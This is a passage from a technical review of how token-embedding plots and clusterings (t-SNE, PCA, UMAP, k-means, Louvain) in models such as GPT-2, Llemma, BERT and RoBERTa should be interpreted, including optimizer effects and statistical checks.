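"Numerals cluster" therefore means something different for each vocabulary. GPT-2 has more than a thousand whole-number tokens, such as "354", counting versions with a leading space. A numeral cluster there would mean that these tokens lie close together. Llemma has only 44 numeric tokens, including characters such as superscripts. These are too few to cover the numbers from 10 to 99, so the model has to build most numbers from single digits, and the same few digits appear in years, prices and equations. A numeral cluster in Llemma would mean only that a few dozen characters lie close together.

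The size of the class also affects t-SNE plots. At a perplexity of 40, most programs let each token's 120 nearest neighbours attract it. In GPT-2, all 120 neighbours of a numeral can be numerals too, but Llemma has only 44 numerals, so at least 77 of the neighbours must be other tokens, which pull the numeral towards other parts of the plot. Llemma's numerals could therefore be tightly grouped in the embedding and still not show up as a separate island. If the numerals were scattered at random, a GPT-2 numeral would have about one other numeral among its 30 nearest neighbours, and a Llemma numeral about one among its 745 nearest. Two neighbouring numerals are therefore much stronger evidence of order in Llemma than in GPT-2.

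Dey and colleagues found no separate group for Llemma's numerals, while Robinson and colleagues place them in two regions of the plot. But Robinson and colleagues also estimated that many of these numerals have a local dimension of zero in the full space, which they take to mean that no other token is near them. Since t-SNE draws even isolated tokens next to others, most of the tokens that appear close together in these two regions may be far apart in the full space.

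The counts also have two problems. Robinson and colleagues say they counted any token containing a numeric character, while Dey and colleagues say they counted only tokens made up entirely of numeric characters, apart from a leading space. A token such as "20th" would fit only the first definition, yet both papers report 1,694 for GPT-2 and 44 for Llemma, so at least one paper probably misdescribes what was counted. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, also state that Llemma and Mistral have identical sets of tokens. Their counts should then be equal, but they are 44 for Llemma and 31 for Mistral. Neither problem is large enough to affect the contrast with GPT-2.

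The t-SNE plot for Llemma has a very small cluster of tokens in the middle with unusually low local dimension, and all of them appear to be non-printing Unicode characters. The Mistral plot has the same cluster, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one t-SNE run. The plots don't explain the cluster, but these characters may hardly ever occur in the training text, which would have left their embeddings close to their starting points, as probably happened to " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J. This could be tested by measuring the distances in the full embedding space and counting how often the characters occur.

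### The tuft in BERT's plot

The mathematician Rami Luisto showed a PCA plot of BERT's token embeddings at a seminar in Helsinki. The cloud resembled Pac-Man, and someone in the audience asked about the tuft of hair on top. Luisto looked through an interactive version of the plot and found that the tuft consisted of numbers, as he describes in *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings*. He then coloured four classes of tokens: numerals of one to four digits, other strings of digits, number words, and Roman numerals.

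PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all set BERT's numerals apart, and this agreement is stronger evidence than any one of the plots. PCA can shrink distances but never increases them, so the gap between the tip of the numeral tuft in the PCA plot and the rest of the cloud is real, but the tuft alone doesn't show that the numerals are close to one another. The separate groups in the t-SNE and UMAP plots suggest that many numerals have other numerals as neighbours.

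The finer details come only from t-SNE and UMAP plots. In the UMAP plot, three-digit numbers split into two parts, roughly according to whether they start with 1. Round numbers such as 1000 and 5000 lie near the three-digit numbers and away from the curve of recent years. "Million" and "billion" are close to adjectives, while "five" and "seventh" are among words for exact small amounts. These patterns make sense linguistically, so they are good candidates for testing in the full space. Luisto is less sure about a large loop in many of the UMAP plots, with rare word fragments on one side and common words on the other. He wonders whether it is an artefact and lists trying other parameter settings as future work. In *About (this blog)* he describes his posts as closer to learning diaries than to scientific results.

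Three months later he ran the same script on ModernBERT, a newer model with about 50,000 tokens. The plots in *ModernBERT's context-free embeddings* look much like the earlier ones, with another Pac-Man shape in the PCA plot and numerals again in separate pieces in the UMAP plot. The numerals separate even though the two vocabularies contain different sets of them (BERT has 258 three-digit and 304 four-digit numerals, and ModernBERT has 877 and 197), so the separation is unlikely to be a quirk of one tokenizer or training run. The similarity in overall shape is harder to interpret, because Luisto judged it by eye and each method tends to give its plots a characteristic look. He also noticed that ModernBERT's embedding matrix has 50,368 rows but its vocabulary has only 50,280 tokens. If he plotted every row, 88 of the dots don't represent tokens.

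*Visualizing BERT*, a teaching page with a t-SNE plot of a larger version of the model, shows a different division. Most word fragments lie in the lower part of the plot, away from whole words. Smaller groups contain verbs with similar meanings, common English suffixes, and the endings of names. The page also plots BERT's position embeddings, which encode each token's place in the text. These are a useful check on t-SNE because their correct order is known. Apart from the first and last positions, the dots formed a nearly unbroken chain from 1 to 510, though the chain was more continuous in some runs than in others.

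Other vocabularies look less orderly. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) includes a t-SNE plot of Mistral Nemo's token embeddings in which numbers, professions and animals form only loose groups in a mostly uniform cloud.

### Choosing the label after seeing the shape

People noticed the tuft in BERT and the knot in Llemma as shapes before they identified the tokens in them. Working in this order is a sensible way to find hypotheses, and it exposes odd tokens that nobody would have thought to check. But it is a weak way to test hypotheses, because tokens have so many properties, such as spelling, length, language, part of speech, topic and frequency, that those in almost any clump will have something in common.

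*LLM Embedding Space*, a blog post written for fun, shows how loose the labels given to clusters can be. It plots the Llama 2 tokens that occur in a sample of Wikipedia, in three dimensions using PCA. One corner seemed to contain the names of "cities or states", but the examples are "Switzerland", "Connecticut" and "irmingham", which are a country, a US state and most of a city's name. The post gives no count of the place names elsewhere in the plot.

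Macijauskas (2024), in *Visualising large language model embeddings*, published the code and random seed for a t-SNE plot of 2,000 BERT tokens, so anyone can redraw it. He coloured six classes, including numbers, months and countries, and concluded that the embeddings have a lot of semantic structure. But his handwritten list of country words includes "state", "international", "world" and "york". It looks as if he picked at least some of them from a group he had already seen in the plot, though he doesn't say so. Words picked that way will look like a group when coloured, whatever they have in common. He didn't colour a random set of tokens for comparison.

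Robinson and colleagues use PCA to plot the tokens around "ember" in Mistral in three dimensions. They label "ember" and "P" as cusps, or sharp points, and ":" and "ly" as pinch points, where the cloud narrows. A cloud reduced from 4,096 dimensions to three can look pinched because of the angle of view, but they also run a statistical test that uses distances in the full space.

It is fairer to choose the class before making the plot and to colour several random sets of the same size for comparison. The random tokens should be about as frequent as those in the class, since frequency affects distances in some models. If the random sets look as compact as the class, the plot is no evidence that the class forms a cluster. This comparison takes a few lines of code, but hardly any published vocabulary plots include it.

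*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) compares the similarities between token embeddings with those predicted from linguistic annotations, rather than looking for visible groups in a plot. It does this for 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. The match was closest about 15% of the way through training.

*Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on English, Spanish or both, and used UMAP to plot 20,000 tokens from each. It coloured each token as English, Spanish or shared according to the token's frequency in each language's training text. This rule doesn't depend on the plots, so nobody could have fitted the labels to the shapes. Models trained on one language had groups dominated by that language, while bilingual models had a mixture. The languages overlapped more when the training text itself switched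 between them. However, the overlap was judged by eye, and some of it may be false neighbours.

In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) took pairs of antonyms and synonyms, subtracted one word's embedding from the other's, and projected the differences with UMAP. As controls, he included random pairs made from the same words. The plot showed a "swirl" in which the real pairs were mostly separate from the random ones. Luisto asks whether he had simply tried many plots and reported the one that looked striking. He argues that he hadn't, because the swirl persisted across UMAP settings and in embeddings from BERT, Word2Vec, GloVe and OpenAI. But it disappeared when he used cosine distance, and when he joined the two vectors end to end instead of subtracting them. With one exception, it also disappeared with PCA and t-SNE. The agreement between models makes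 an accident in one dataset unlikely, but the swirl could still come from the way UMAP handles differences between vectors. Running the same steps on random vectors would help settle this.

Plots of whole vocabularies from models released in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, covers five models from 2025, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B, and the older Llama 3.1 8B. Hu built a network for each model, rather than a scatter plot, by linking every two tokens whose cosine similarity was above a threshold. At thresholds that gave each token about two links on average, the largest connected group held 2–13% of the vocabulary. In random vectors with the same mean and covariance, it held 17–55%, although about as many tokens had at least one link. The linked tokens of the real models therefore form many small, separate clusters,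 which the random vectors lack. Between 34% and 45% of these clusters contain only variants of one string, with different capitals or spaces. The contrast with random vectors remained when Hu merged all such variants, but what the other clusters have in common is still unknown.

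## What the directions of greatest variance record

One can find out what an axis of a PCA plot records by listing the tokens at either end. In the models studied so far, the directions of greatest variance mostly sort tokens by how common they are, whether they start with a space, and which script or format they belong to. Differences in meaning also appear, but more often along directions of lower variance or within a small class of words.

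### Frequency and spaces in GPT-2

In December 2021 a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, explored the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model without looking at its activity on any text. The researcher's notes are informal and contain few numbers. As part of this work, the researcher computed a singular value decomposition of the embedding matrix. PCA uses the same factorisation but first subtracts the average embedding, a step the researcher skipped.

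The first direction was almost exactly the direction of the average embedding. The longest and shortest embeddings tended to lie at its ends, and common tokens had shorter embeddings on average. Dimension 138 of the original 768 contributed a lot to this direction and also tracked frequency. The first direction, embedding length and dimension 138 may therefore all record frequency, though the notes don't give the strength of the correlations. Along the second and third directions, tokens with a leading space formed one cloud and tokens without one formed another.

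A small clump also stood apart in a plot of embedding length against dimension 138. Many of its tokens seemed to come from machine-readable text such as web page code. The researcher guessed that they were common in the text used to build the tokenizer but not in the text used to train the model. If so, they would be similar to the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J.

PCA can rank spacing above meaning because it orders directions by variance, and a distinction that affects many tokens adds more variance. A gap of size D that separates a fraction p of the tokens from the rest contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance.

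| Distinction in GPT-2's vocabulary | Share of tokens | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A property that half the tokens have | 50% | 0.25 D² |
| Containing a numeric character | 3.4% | 0.033 D² |
| Being one of 12 month names | 0.024% | 0.00024 D² |

To contribute as much variance as a property that splits the vocabulary in half, the months would have to be about 32 times as far from the other tokens as the two halves are from each other.

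PCA subtracts the average embedding, so the average can't become an axis in the plot. But the difference between tokens with and without a leading space remains, as does any spread of common and rare tokens along the old first direction. The first two axes for GPT-2 may therefore show mainly spacing and frequency. "dog" and " dog" could land in different clouds even though, according to the notes, such pairs have similar embeddings.

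### Where the shared average comes from

A long average vector is partly a by-product of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights during training. At each step, the computed change to the output row of the token that came next is equal and opposite to the sum of the changes to all the other rows. Plain gradient descent applies these changes without rescaling them individually, so the average row stays where it started.

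Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, divides each adjustment by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed that this breaks the balance. Rare tokens usually have small gradients, so Adam magnifies their adjustments and the vocabulary as a whole drifts away from the origin. They trained pairs of models with 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters, one with standard Adam and the other with a version that scales all tokens' adjustments equally.

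| | Standard Adam | Equal scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the average embedding, relative to the average length | 0.40 to 0.82 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Correlation between a token's length and its frequency | −0.66 to −0.41 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| Correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings of word pairs | 0.03 to 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.67 |

If all embeddings had the same length, a ratio of 0.82 would mean that the mean embedding accounts for 67% of the sum of squares, and a ratio of 0.40 would mean 16%. Either share would dominate an uncentred decomposition, since each of the 768 dimensions carries only 0.13% on average. The drift could also explain why GPT-2's first direction tracks frequency, because rare tokens get the largest pushes and their embeddings would end up longer and further out.

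The link between length and frequency depends on how a model was trained, since it reversed on the same data in the second row. The rise and fall in OLMo's shared matrix fits neither pattern.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, proved that without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, Adam, Adafactor and Lion move the average, while gradient descent with momentum, Shampoo and Muon leave it fixed. Kar also found that Adam-like optimizers give very rare tokens less probability than their frequency warrants. This bias is a separate effect, and subtracting the average doesn't remove it. It depends on how often a token appears in a batch, so the large batches of modern training should confine it to extremely rare tokens.

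Frequency also shapes input rows that are separate from the output matrix. In Pythia 12B, *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* found that the distances between words increasingly matched their frequency ranks throughout training, long after the match with parts of speech had peaked. The distance measure compared only the rank order of each vector's entries, so differences in vector length can't explain this. Of the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 had lost all trace of their random starting arrangement.

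The output matrix encodes token frequency in the directions with the smallest singular values as well as those with the largest. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, constructed an artificial internal vector that gives tokens scores in line with their frequencies. They then removed one singular direction at a time and measured how much the scores of the 100 most common tokens changed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, removing the directions with the largest and smallest singular values changed these scores most. The scores of rare tokens and randomly chosen tokens changed much less. Dropping the first few components from a plot would therefore remove only part of the frequency signal.

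This signal can interfere with analysis. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick looked up the tokens closest to various vectors inside GPT-2. The results were often all very common or all very rare tokens, and he filtered those out.

### Token groups in three output matrices

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied an uncentred decomposition to the output matrices of GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI), Gemma-2-2B (Google) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (Alibaba). It takes five lines of code. If O is the output matrix and O = U S Wᵀ, a final internal vector h gives the tokens the scores

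Oh = s₁(w₁·h)u₁ + s₂(w₂·h)u₂ + …

Each uₖ holds one number per token. When h points along wₖ, the tokens with the highest numbers in uₖ get the highest scores. Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions and measured how similar their rows are with a "Vocabulary Cluster Score":

VCS = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ cos(oₐ, o_b), summed over all pairs a < b.

Here oₐ is the output row of token a, and k is 20, so the score is the average cosine similarity of 190 pairs.

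| Model | First singular value | Second | Ratio | Mean VCS | Group with the highest VCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 0.14 | Punctuation and short common words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 | 0.39 | Old spellings with a long s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 | 0.25 | Hangul, the Korean script |

Printers used the long s (ſ) before the nineteenth century in words like "itſelf". In GPT-OSS-120B, the tokens listed at one end of other directions are numerals, words in full capitals, Chinese characters, or an underscore followed by a letter. Gemma also has separate directions for closing brackets in code, French plural adjectives, and adverbs such as "ironically" and "inevitably". Miyashita withheld vocabulary from some Qwen directions as inappropriate.

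Many of these groups share a script or a format, as in GPT-2. The adverbs are a clear exception.

### How much the lists show

The first singular value may mostly reflect the average row. If μ is the average row and C is the covariance matrix of the centred rows, the uncentred decomposition finds the main directions of

C + μμᵀ.

*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) examined this in models that turn whole texts into vectors. The first uncentred direction nearly matched the direction of the mean when |μ|² was much larger than the greatest variance in C, but not in a model where |μ|² was only about 1.5 times that variance.

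Based on the squares of Miyashita's ratios, the first direction accounts for about 4, 15 and 35 times as much of the sum of squares as the second. An average row far from zero would produce gaps like these. Miyashita doesn't report the average, so how much it contributes is unknown, but subtracting it and repeating the decomposition would take only one more line of code.

The average also has no effect on which token the model picks. Adding the same vector m to every row adds m·h to every score, and softmax gives the same probabilities when all scores change by the same amount. Because of this, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) can subtract the average after every training step in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, which keeps the scores from growing out of control. Any part of the first singular direction that comes from the average has no effect on token selection,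 although Miyashita calls the singular directions "the fundamental axes" of that selection.

Even after centring, the leading directions are not necessarily the most important ones for prediction. A singular value measures only how widely the tokens spread along a direction, counting rare and common tokens equally. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, centred the output matrices of ten models and altered the models' internal vectors along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. On average, this changed the predictions several times as much as random changes of the same length. The vocabulary as a whole varies little along these directions, but the few plausible next tokens can differ along them.

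The lists also show only one end of each direction, and which end they show is arbitrary, just as a PCA axis may come out mirrored. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) interprets the two ends of a singular vector as separate features for this reason. In the Redwood notes on GPT-2, every token happened to have a negative value on the first direction, so a list of the 20 "highest" tokens would have contained those that project onto it most weakly.

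This could explain why the listed end of the first direction has very common tokens in GPT-OSS-120B, such as the comma and "the", but obsolete spellings in Gemma. Both directions may track token frequency, with opposite ends listed. Printing the 20 tokens that score lowest along each direction as well would be a simple check.

Twenty tokens at the end of an axis are not necessarily a cluster. In GPT-OSS-120B, tokens with similar values on the third direction can still differ in the other 2,879 coordinates. The twenty at one end have a VCS of 0.10, so a typical pair is about 84 degrees apart, even though some of them, such as " Colours", " Ages" and " Batteries", look like category names.

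A higher VCS is better evidence, but the way the rows are selected raises it. If each of the 20 rows has a cosine of c with wₖ and they are otherwise unrelated, their average cosine with one another is c². A long average row also raises the score, by different amounts in different models. Miyashita gives no score for random tokens, so comparing models by VCS is risky. Within Gemma, however, one of the first 20 directions has a VCS of only 0.16, so the average row alone is unlikely to explain the 0.88 for the long-s spellings. Those tokens do seem to point in nearly the same direction, but the score doesn't show whether other tokens are just as close to them or where the remaining long-s tokens lie.

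Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training data must include a substantial volume of digitised historical documents. But the spellings may instead have been common in the tokenizer's text and rare in the model's, in which case Adam could have pushed their rows in similar directions. Deciding between these explanations would require counts from the training text, which Miyashita didn't have.

The paper also describes the three patterns of singular values as different "design philosophies" and suggests that Google's training may encourage Gemma's pattern, though it calls this idea unverified. The experiments with Adam suggest a simpler possible explanation, which is how the optimizer scales its adjustments to the embeddings. Changing only this scaling raised the smallest singular value from 0.3–1.2% of the largest to 1.5–6.9%.

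In another comparison, Gemma's directions hardly changed between the base model and the version trained to follow instructions, while several of Qwen's did. One of Qwen's token lists changed from brackets to words in several languages. But Qwen's second to twentieth singular values are close together, falling from 22.88 to 14.31, and a small change to the matrix can mix directions with similar singular values. Comparing the space these directions span together would be more reliable than comparing them one by one.

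Some of the reported scores also disagree. For GPT-OSS-120B, the summary table gives a maximum of 0.30, on the first direction, but the appendix gives 0.41 for the same direction. The appendix lists 15 tokens per direction instead of 20, which may explain the difference. For Qwen, the table gives a maximum of 0.64, but the text reports two directions at 0.66. These discrepancies don't change which groups appear in the lists, but they are a reason not to rely much on small differences in VCS.

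### Predicting the components from word counts

All these labels came from looking at the results. A stronger test is to predict the components in advance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, do this for older word embeddings such as Word2Vec. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear near each other. The table

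M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

has a 0 wherever two words occur together as often as chance would predict. If they do so twice as often, the entry is 2/3. The leading eigenvectors of M* are the patterns, with one number per word, that best reproduce the whole table. Each principal component of the word embeddings is approximately one of these patterns, multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

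For example, how often two month names appear together depends mostly on the time between the months, so January relates to March roughly as June does to August. The components must then be waves around the calendar. The first two are a cosine and a sine with a period of one year, and plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle. A sequence of years has a beginning and an end, so the years form a rippled curve instead. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of a language model. The curve of recent years in the t-SNE and UMAP plots of BERT may have the same origin.

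The months formed a circle at moderate embedding sizes even after every sentence that mentions two months was removed. The pattern remained because many other words also vary with the time of year.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this approach to sets of words with other symmetries. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies it to a taxonomy of words and finds that co-occurrence falls quickly with distance in the taxonomy. Later eigenvectors add progressively finer distinctions, so a plot of two components would show only the coarsest ones.

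The theory fits simple word embeddings better than the vocabulary of a language model, which includes word fragments and spacing variants. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives a similar formula for models that predict the next token, with contexts in place of neighbouring words, and illustrates it on a simplified dataset. The theory also does not obviously explain a strong frequency axis, because M* compares each pair with chance, which largely removes the effect of word frequency. Adam's drift could explain this axis.

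Karkada and colleagues ran PCA on the twelve months alone, after subtracting their average. In a PCA plot of the whole vocabulary, twelve tokens have almost no influence on the axes, so the months' circle could shrink to a dot. Running PCA separately on a class chosen in advance shows its internal order better, but can't show whether the class stands apart from other tokens.

### What centring and normalising do to a plot

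Subtracting the average (centring) and scaling every embedding to the same length (normalising) affect each kind of plot differently.

| | PCA | t-SNE with Euclidean distance | UMAP with cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centring | No change, since PCA already does it | No change | Changes the neighbours |
| Normalising | Changes the plot | Changes the neighbours | No change |

The made-up tokens A = (3, 1), B = (9, 2) and C = (1, 2) show how much centring can change cosine similarity. Their average is (4.33, 1.67).

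| Pair | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring | Euclidean distance, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.99 | −0.92 | 6.08 |
| A and C | 0.71 | 0.85 | 2.24 |

Before centring, A's nearest neighbour by cosine is B. After centring, it is C, and B points in almost the opposite direction from A. Centring could therefore change a UMAP plot based on cosine a lot, while a standard t-SNE plot of the same tokens would stay the same.

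Normalising keeps differences in length from separating common and rare tokens, but it doesn't remove all information about frequency. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of −0.63 between how often a token occurs and the variance of the entries in its embedding. Information about frequency was still present after the model's own normalisation step had made the lengths equal.

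Normalising after centring can also break up a real cluster. Suppose several rarely trained tokens each lie 0.1 from the average in unrelated directions, so that any two are about 0.14 apart. Scaling their centred vectors to length 1 moves them about 1.41 apart, as far as any two unrelated tokens. They would then appear scattered across the plot instead of clustered near the average.

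## Groups found in the full space, without a plot

A clustering algorithm can use all 768 or 4,096 coordinates of the token embeddings, which avoids the errors of flattening them to two dimensions. Researchers have mostly used k-means, which divides the tokens among a fixed number of centres, and community detection, which links each token to its neighbours and looks for densely connected parts of the network. Both have produced groups of first names, years, countries and unpleasant adjectives. They also produce groups from random points, so a group isn't evidence until it has been compared with something else, such as ratings of the words or a list of place names.

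### How k-means divides the tokens

The user of k-means picks the number of groups, k. The program places k centres, for example on k random tokens, and then repeats two steps. It assigns every token to the nearest centre, and it moves each centre to the average position of its tokens. Both steps reduce the sum

Σᵢ |xᵢ − cᵢ|²,

where cᵢ is the centre of token i's group. The program stops when no token changes groups. A different start can lead to different groups.

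K-means always returns the number of groups the user asked for, whether or not the data has gaps. Suppose the points are the whole numbers from 1 to 100 on a line, and the user asks for four groups. The best division is 1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100, which separates 25 from 26 even though they are as close as any two points. A k-means group can therefore be a slice of a continuous cloud. K-means also always puts a flat boundary between two groups, so a flat boundary is not evidence that the groups are distinct clusters.

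The number of groups, k, determines how broad each group is. Grindrod and Grindrod divided all of RoBERTa's tokens into 200 groups, with about 250 tokens per group on average. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) divided RoBERTa's 30,932 whole words into 40 groups, with about 770 per group on average. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tried five values of k between 10 and 5,000 on the output matrix of the open model OLMoE. The groups ranged from broad topics such as biology at small k to themes as narrow as bees and honey at large k.

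### Two hundred groups in RoBERTa

Grindrod and Grindrod found 200 groups in RoBERTa, ranging in size from one token to 1,524. They set aside 74 that either contained only symbols and word fragments or were tiny and covered only one word. In many of the others, the tokens share a written form or part of speech. Some groups are all capitalised or all lower-case, some contain only adjectives or adverbs, and some contain only words ending in "-ing" or "-ed".

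They list 67 groups whose members have related meanings, with the five tokens nearest the centre of each. The groups of countries, time zones and clothes are convincing. But spelling often divides words with the same kind of meaning. One group of colours and flavours has " Blue", " Chocolate" and " Green" near its centre, while another has " orange", " chocolate" and " purple". First names with a leading space are in a different group from those without one.

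Other labels are less convincing. The five central tokens of the "Commerce" group are " transformation", " implementation", " reduction", " evaluation" and " inception", which all end in "-tion" and have little to do with commerce. The "High register terms" group includes "esteem", "terrorism" and "significant", and all five of its central tokens lack a leading space. Grindrod and Grindrod chose the labels after reading the groups, so a label shows only that some description fits. A fairer test would be to add an unrelated word to each group and ask someone who hasn't seen the labels to find it.

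### Comparing the groups with word ratings

Their second study relies less on judgement. Psychologists have asked people to rate thousands of English words for pleasantness, concreteness, the age at which they learned the word, and iconicity, which is how much a word's form resembles its meaning (as in "boom"). Grindrod and Grindrod used these ratings and a fifth set, for taboo, to test whether each group differed from a random selection of words. They gave a rating to only one spelling variant of each word, to avoid counting "dog" and "Dog" separately.

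Cluster 172 has " horrible", " bizarre" and " ridiculous" near its centre, and 340 of its words have a pleasantness rating. The table sorts these words by the whole-number part of their rating and compares the number at each level with the average for a random set of 340.

| Pleasantness | Words in cluster 172 | Average for a random set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 117 | 22 |
| 3 | 149 | 38 |
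| 4 | 52 | 68 |
| 5 | 12 | 117 |
| 6 | 6 | 68 |
| 7 | 0 | 23 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

About 79% of the words in cluster 172 have a rating below 4, compared with 18% of all rated words. If pⱼ is the share of all rated words in row j, and Cⱼ is the number of the group's m words in that row, then the probability that a random set has exactly the group's counts is

m! / (C₁! C₂! … C₈!) × p₁^C₁ × p₂^C₂ × … × p₈^C₈.

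The natural logarithm of this probability is −354.7 for cluster 172 and usually about −20 for a random set of the same size. Grindrod and Grindrod drew 100,000 random sets for each group and called the group sensitive to a rating if the probability of a random set scoring as low as the group was less than 0.00005.

| Rating | Tokens with a rating | Sensitive groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
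| Age of acquisition | 10,574 | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 8,751 | 27 |
| Iconicity | 8,909 | 9 |

Six groups were sensitive to the taboo rating, which covered far fewer words than the other ratings. Across all ratings, 73 of the 200 groups were sensitive to at least one.

Chance can't explain these results. Five ratings and 200 groups make 1,000 tests, which would yield about 0.05 false positives at a threshold of 0.00005. The real number is somewhat higher, because Grindrod and Grindrod discount three positive results from groups with only one or five rated words. A single rated word can't give a result as rare as the threshold requires, so the test evidently exceeded its stated error rate in very small groups. This doesn't affect groups like cluster 172.

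A harder problem is that a group could beat a random set of words without having anything to do with meaning. For example, people rate most adverbs as abstract, so a group of words ending in "-ly" would probably count as sensitive to concreteness. Grindrod and Grindrod acknowledge that a group may reflect a property related to the rating, not the rating itself, and that age of acquisition correlates with word frequency. They consider it implausible that purely grammatical groups would match ratings like these, but it seems quite plausible for concreteness, which had the most sensitive groups.

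The results for pleasantness are harder to explain by grammar. Cluster 175 has " incredible", " fantastic" and " remarkable" near its centre. These are adjectives, like the central words of cluster 172, yet k-means put the two sets in different groups. Drawing the random sets from words with the same part of speech and a similar frequency would show how many of the other results still hold.

Embeddings can also reflect meaning without forming groups. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for directions in the embedding matrices of Google's Gemma 3 models. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them to get a direction. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the embeddings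 of 301 words. The cosines correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the US.

### Categories from psychology experiments

Using existing categories avoids the problem of choosing labels after the fact. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They ran k-means on the items' input embeddings in more than 40 models, with as many groups as categories. The adjusted mutual information between groups and categories averaged about 0.45, where 0 means they match no better than chance and 1 means they match exactly.

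This is better evidence for groups based on meaning than a list of labels is. All the items are nouns, so differences in part of speech can't explain the agreement. But the match is far from perfect, and the test covers only the chosen items. Furniture tends to separate from birds, but the test doesn't show whether it separates from the tens of thousands of other tokens in a vocabulary. The embeddings also contained little information about how typical an item is of its category. In most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

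Some of these categories are already present in the statistics of the training text. *Context Staircase* (2026) counted which tokens follow each token in a corpus of 36 billion tokens, without using a model, and plotted the results with PCA. Colours, family roles, countries and programming languages each had their own region. A model that learns to predict the next token is therefore likely to reproduce such groups. However, a PCA plot of a few hand-picked categories is weak evidence of how sharp the groups are.

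### Finding communities in a network of neighbours

Khatir and colleagues used community detection to group tokens in ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT), T5 (a Google model that turns one text into another) and Llama 3. They linked each token to its k nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and weighted the links with UMAP's formula, but skipped UMAP's two-dimensional layout because it can lose information.

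They then applied the Louvain method to the network. At first, every token is its own community. The program considers moving each token into the community of one of its neighbours, and makes the move that most increases a quantity called modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ/2m], summed over pairs in the same community.

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between tokens i and j, sᵢ is the total weight of token i's links, and m is the total weight of all links. The term sᵢsⱼ/2m is the average weight the pair would have if the links were random but each token kept its total. Modularity is therefore high when communities have more internal links than expected by chance. When no move raises modularity, the program turns each community into a single point and starts again.

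The number of neighbours largely determines how many communities are found, though nobody has to choose the number of communities directly. Khatir and colleagues started with 100 neighbours, then used smaller numbers of neighbours to divide each community further.

| Neighbours per token | ALBERT | T5 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 75 | 133 | 115 | 23 |
| 50 | 1,058 | 1,203 | 844 |
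| 25 | 4,442 | 4,551 | 6,044 |
| 12 | 7,718 | 8,137 | 18,644 |
| 6 | 8,626 | 9,407 | 32,535 |

With 100 neighbours, all of T5's tokens belong to one community. With six, the average community in each model has three or four tokens. The large communities are broad classes such as names or adverbs, and the small ones are mostly forms of the same word.

The method tends to merge small communities and break up large ones, according to *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011). Like k-means, it can also find groups where there are none. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) describes a random network in which a search found communities with a modularity of 0.391. *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection* proposes calling a network modular only if its modularity exceeds what random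 networks would reach. Hu's comparison of real and random vectors was a check of this kind. Khatir and colleagues report no such comparison, so their case depends on how well the communities match outside information.

UMAP's weighting formula gives every token at least one link of full weight, so even isolated tokens end up in communities.

### Names, places and capital letters

The outside information for names and places came from two public databases, one with 730,000 first names and 983,000 surnames, and the other with more than 150,000 cities. Precision is the share of a community's tokens that appear in the relevant list. In ALBERT, precision averaged 0.81 with 75 neighbours and 0.76 with 50 or 25.

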